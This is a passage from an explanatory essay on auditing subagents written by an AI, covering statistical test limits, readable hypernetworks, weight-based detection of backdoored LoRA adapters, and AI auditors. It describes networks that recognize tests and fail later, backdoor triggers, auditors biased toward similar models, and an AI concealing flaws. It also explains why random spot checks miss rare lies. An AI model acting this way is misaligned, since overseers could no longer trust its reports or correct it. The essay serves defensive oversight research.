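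The example is a worst case, and a generator doesn't have to write arbitrary programs. For instance, a routing helper that keeps nothing between requests can't count down to a failure. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each request and gives the same answer to the same input, so an auditor could in principle test every input. If each input lists which of 20 shelves to visit, there are about a million possible inputs. With 100 shelves there are about $1.3\times10^{30}$, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

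An auditor that understands a subagent's weights may not need to test it. The flawed delivery planner in the toy example chose correctly between plans A and B, but its total weights, 1 for speed and 0.7 for safety, show that it values an extra point of safety at only 0.7 points of speed, whichever plans it compares. Demski and Garrabrant likewise say that their example would be easy if the auditor could examine the code. But machine learning usually produces something much harder to read.

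For networks that nobody can read, random tests still give some information. If a network passes $n$ random tests, its failure rate $p$ is probably low, since a network with a high failure rate would rarely pass them all. The usual 95% upper limit comes from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{or}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

So after 100 successes the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. These limits hold only if the tests resemble the situations the network will face at work. If the warehouse's trucks break down on 5% of days, a two-week trial has a 49% chance of including no breakdowns, and a 60-day trial has about a 5% chance. In a trial with no breakdowns, a reporting helper that counts labels would pass every test.

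The limit also assumes that the network treats tests like any other input. A network that could recognize a test might wait until afterward to fail. Demski and Garrabrant consider repeatedly simulating the end of testing, so that the system can't tell when its real work has started. They doubt this would be enough, because tests usually establish good behaviour on average, and a deliberate failure can come at the moment when it does the most damage.

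The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how a network behaves from its internal workings, without relying on samples. One of its rules is never to assume that a model's average loss is low just because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. This is much stricter than ordinary statistical practice. ARC thinks such methods might help with models that behave well in order to deceive their testers. These methods would suit a generator's audit of its subagents for the same reason, if they can be made to work for large networks.

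### Writing networks that are easier to read

A generator could make its own audit easier by writing simpler networks. *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (Liao, Liu and Tegmark, 2023) gives a small demonstration of this. Its hypernetwork wrote networks with 48 hidden units that add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. The hypernetwork's training penalized complexity as well as error, and the researchers could adjust the balance between them.

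In 33 runs with different random seeds, the hypernetwork found three main methods. The researchers had expected only one, the "double-sided" method. It uses two units for each number $x$, one that responds when $x$ is positive and one that responds when $x$ is negative:

$$|x|=\operatorname{ReLU}(x)+\operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$$

$\operatorname{ReLU}$ leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. (The networks actually used a smoother function with a similar shape.) The most common method, which the researchers call the "pudding" algorithm, adds up all the numbers with their signs, then corrects for the negative ones:

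$$\sum_i|x_i|=\sum_i x_i+2\sum_i\operatorname{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For the numbers 3, −2 and −1, the plain sum is 0 and the correction is $2\times(2+1)=6$, so the total is 6, which is correct. This method can work with 17 hidden units, whereas the double-sided method needs 32. The third method adds up many randomly oriented curves to approximate the function's overall shape.

The researchers also trained a network with the same layout in the ordinary way. It had a lower error than the generated networks, but its weights were so tangled that the researchers could only hypothesize about how it worked. The company in the warehouse example might face the same choice between a more accurate helper and one it could check.

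Some of the hypernetworks could also write networks for lists longer or shorter than those they had seen in training. An auditor who understood the method in one of these networks would have a good start on the others. Still, Liao and colleagues had to work out the pudding algorithm after the hypernetwork had found it, and they already knew the correct answer to the task. Even a readable network needs an auditor who can interpret it, and nobody knows whether a complexity penalty would keep a purchasing helper readable.

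*Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) describes a different design, in which a large, hard-to-interpret hypernetwork reads a row of a table and writes a simple, readable model to make the prediction for that row. If a purchasing helper worked like this, a manager could see how heavily it weighed price and stock in any one order. But the hypernetwork can write different weights for the next order, so checking one decision doesn't show how the helper will make the next, and the company would still need to audit the hypernetwork.

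### Finding faults in an adapter's weights

Large networks are too complicated to read in this way, but some faults may leave statistical traces in their weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for adapters with a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. For example, the model might output "HACKED" whenever it sees the letters "cf".

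Their detector never runs the model. It measures how an adapter's changes to a matrix are spread across different directions. A standard calculation breaks the change into separate directions and gives each a strength $\sigma_j$, called a singular value. Two of the detector's measurements are the share of the strongest direction, $\pi_1$, and the entropy $H$, which is higher when the strength is more evenly spread:

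$$\pi_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k\sigma_k},\qquad H=-\sum_j\pi_j\log\pi_j$$

If the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, the strongest direction has a share of 0.8 and the entropy is 0.64. If they are 4, 3 and 3, the share is 0.4 and the entropy is 1.09. The researchers expected backdoors to look more like the first case, because a simple link from a trigger to a response can dominate the change. The detector takes five such measurements from each of four matrices and combines the 20 numbers into one score.

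Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built separate detectors for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They set up each detector with 400 normal adapters and 100 backdoored ones, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

With 50 backdoored adapters and no misses, the true miss rate could still be almost 6%, by the same reasoning as before. A bigger limitation is that the test adapters had the same two triggers as the examples used to set up the detector. The useful signals also differed between model families, so a detector needs labelled examples from each new family. The researchers didn't test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

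A backdoor is a narrow fault, and an auditor of subagents would also want to know what an adapter had been trained to pursue. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) addresses this question more directly. Paul made 38 adapters for one Llama model. Some were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, but with the preferences reversed so that the model learned to favour the worse answer. Others were made by steering, which adds a calculated direction directly to the adapter without gradient descent. The main analyses excluded the remaining four, which came from an earlier trial.

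The last column of the table gives the share of 330 harmful requests that the adapted model complied with, according to an AI safety classifier.

| Adapters | Number | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally on good answers | 10 | 11.2% |
| Trained to prefer more harmful answers | 8 | 26.6% |
| Trained to prefer less helpful answers | 6 | 15.3% |
| Made by steering | 10 | Not meaningful, because the output was incoherent |

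A classifier given only statistics about the weights separated normal adapters from altered ones perfectly. It could also tell the two reversed objectives apart, although the researcher had used the same training method and settings for both. Excluding adapters that were made by steering or left over from the trial, its score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance across the remaining 24. This correlation mostly reflects the difference between normal and altered adapters, and is weak evidence of which altered adapters were worse.

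These results suggest that an adapter's weights can carry information about its objective. But the tests used only two to five adapters of each kind, and Paul suggests they may have been too easy. They also depended on labelled examples of each objective. The warehouse company has no adapters labelled "pursues printed labels", and it might not know that it needs them.

The classifier also failed completely on adapters made in an unfamiliar way. After learning from normal and DPO adapters, it rated every steered adapter as less altered than every DPO adapter. Steering had broken the model's ability to write coherent text, so this result may reflect broken adapters more than steering in general. Even so, a detector that learned from trained adapters might not recognize a flaw in adapters written by a hypernetwork.

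The warehouse AI could help with this by writing hundreds of adapters with known flaws and hundreds without, to train a detector. The detector would be suited to the company's own helpers, but its examples of flaws would come from the AI under suspicion.

### AI models as auditors

AI models can already do some auditing without reading weights. When Chen and colleagues tested methods for correcting alignment failures, an AI auditor invented new situations to see whether the failures would return. That auditor was looking for a known failure, but an auditor of the warehouse's helpers might have to discover an objective that nobody had described to it.

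Paul's study gives a small example of an AI judge finding something unexpected. He used a small safety classifier, Llama Guard, to judge whether the adapted models complied with harmful requests, then had GPT-4o check a sample of its verdicts. In the output of the adapter trained longest to prefer harmful answers, GPT-4o caught three harmful responses that the classifier had missed. In two of them, the model refused the request and then offered related help that served the same purpose. An auditor that counted refusals would have scored both as successful refusals. No normal adapter produced responses of this kind.

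The check also corrected an error in the other direction. Llama Guard rated 99.4% of the steered models' responses as unsafe, but GPT-4o judged none of 300 harmful because the text was incoherent repetition. If Paul had relied on Llama Guard alone, he would have reported that steering made the models dangerous.

### An honest audit by the wrong standard

Suppose the warehouse AI is a competent auditor. It could be honest and still mislead the managers, because it would judge the helpers by $G$. It would approve a reporting helper that counts labels as deliveries and consider one that counts real deliveries faulty.

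An AI could also audit by the right standard but be biased towards helpers like itself. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. This bias doesn't require loyalty, since a judge that believes a false answer will mark it correct when another model gives it. It would be especially worrying if the helpers were adapters on the generator's own base model.

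Finally, an AI that wanted to protect its objective might conceal what it had found.

The managers should draw different conclusions in these cases. Suppose 20% of the AI's helpers have inherited the printed-label mistake, the others are sound, and the audit includes days when trucks break down. The pass rates below are invented, and the last column follows from them.

| Auditor | Sound helpers passed | Flawed helpers passed | Flawed share of those passed |
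|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the company's standard | 95% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Uses the company's standard, but favours similar models | 95% | 60% | 14% |
| Conceals the flaw by passing every helper | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Honestly applies $G$ | 5% | 95% | 83% |

When the auditor conceals the flaw, a helper that passes is as likely to be flawed as it was before the audit. The honest auditor with the wrong standard does more harm here, because it rejects most of the sound helpers. If the managers deploy whatever it approves, they will be worse off than if they had picked helpers at random.

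A mistaken definition is also the easiest problem to correct. If the managers ask what the AI counts as a delivery, an honest AI will tell them that it counts printed labels. They can then give it a better definition and ask for a new audit. Bias is harder to find by asking, because the auditor may not be able to detect it in its own judgments. An AI that is concealing something could tell the managers what they want to hear.

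The managers could check some of the AI's reports themselves. If they check 10% at random and can recognize any false report they check, an AI that makes 20 false reports has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. An AI that makes only one has a 10% chance. Random checks therefore work well against routine dishonesty but would probably miss an AI that lies only about one important helper.

### What an outside auditor would need

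To rely on an audit, the company needs a standard that doesn't come from the generator. For the reporting helper, this could be confirmation from customers that their orders arrived. With such a standard, an honest audit would no longer approve helpers for serving $G$. But the company's standard can also be wrong, for example if it repeats the company's original scoring mistake. The standard also has to cover the kind of failure the helper has. Paul's classifier flagged as altered the adapters that were trained to be less helpful, but a test of harmful compliance found little wrong with them because it wasn't designed to measure helpfulness.

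An outside auditor also needs the weights of the helper, its base model and, ideally, the generator. With these, it can run the helper on any input, remove the adapter to see what changes, and use detectors like those above. An auditor with only the generator's description of the helper can't tell whether the description is true. Even with the weights, the auditor may not understand what the helper does, and it has to know that the weights it examined are the ones in use. If the generator writes a new adapter for every request, there may be no finished helper to examine in advance. The company could save each adapter and check a sample afterwards, or audit the generator.

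Someone other than the generator should write the test cases and keep some of them secret. A generator that sees all the tests can rewrite its helpers until they pass, even without meaning to cheat. When Chen and colleagues' automated researchers had only one test to optimize, they produced improvements that didn't generalize. Secret tests would still miss failures in situations nobody thought to include, but an outside auditor could simulate a broken-down truck, which the warehouse AI might never have considered relevant.

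Using auditors of different origin makes it less likely that one bias will decide the result. GPT-4o's correction of Llama Guard shows how useful a second judge can be. But models from different companies also share mistakes, so agreement between them isn't proof that they're right. It would be better to plant known flaws in some subagents and choose auditors that find different flaws from one another.

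The generator's own report can still be useful. If the warehouse AI reports that a helper gives wrong answers when trucks break down, an outside auditor can test that claim in a few minutes. A claim that the helper has no flaws is much harder to test, so the auditor should give it much less weight.
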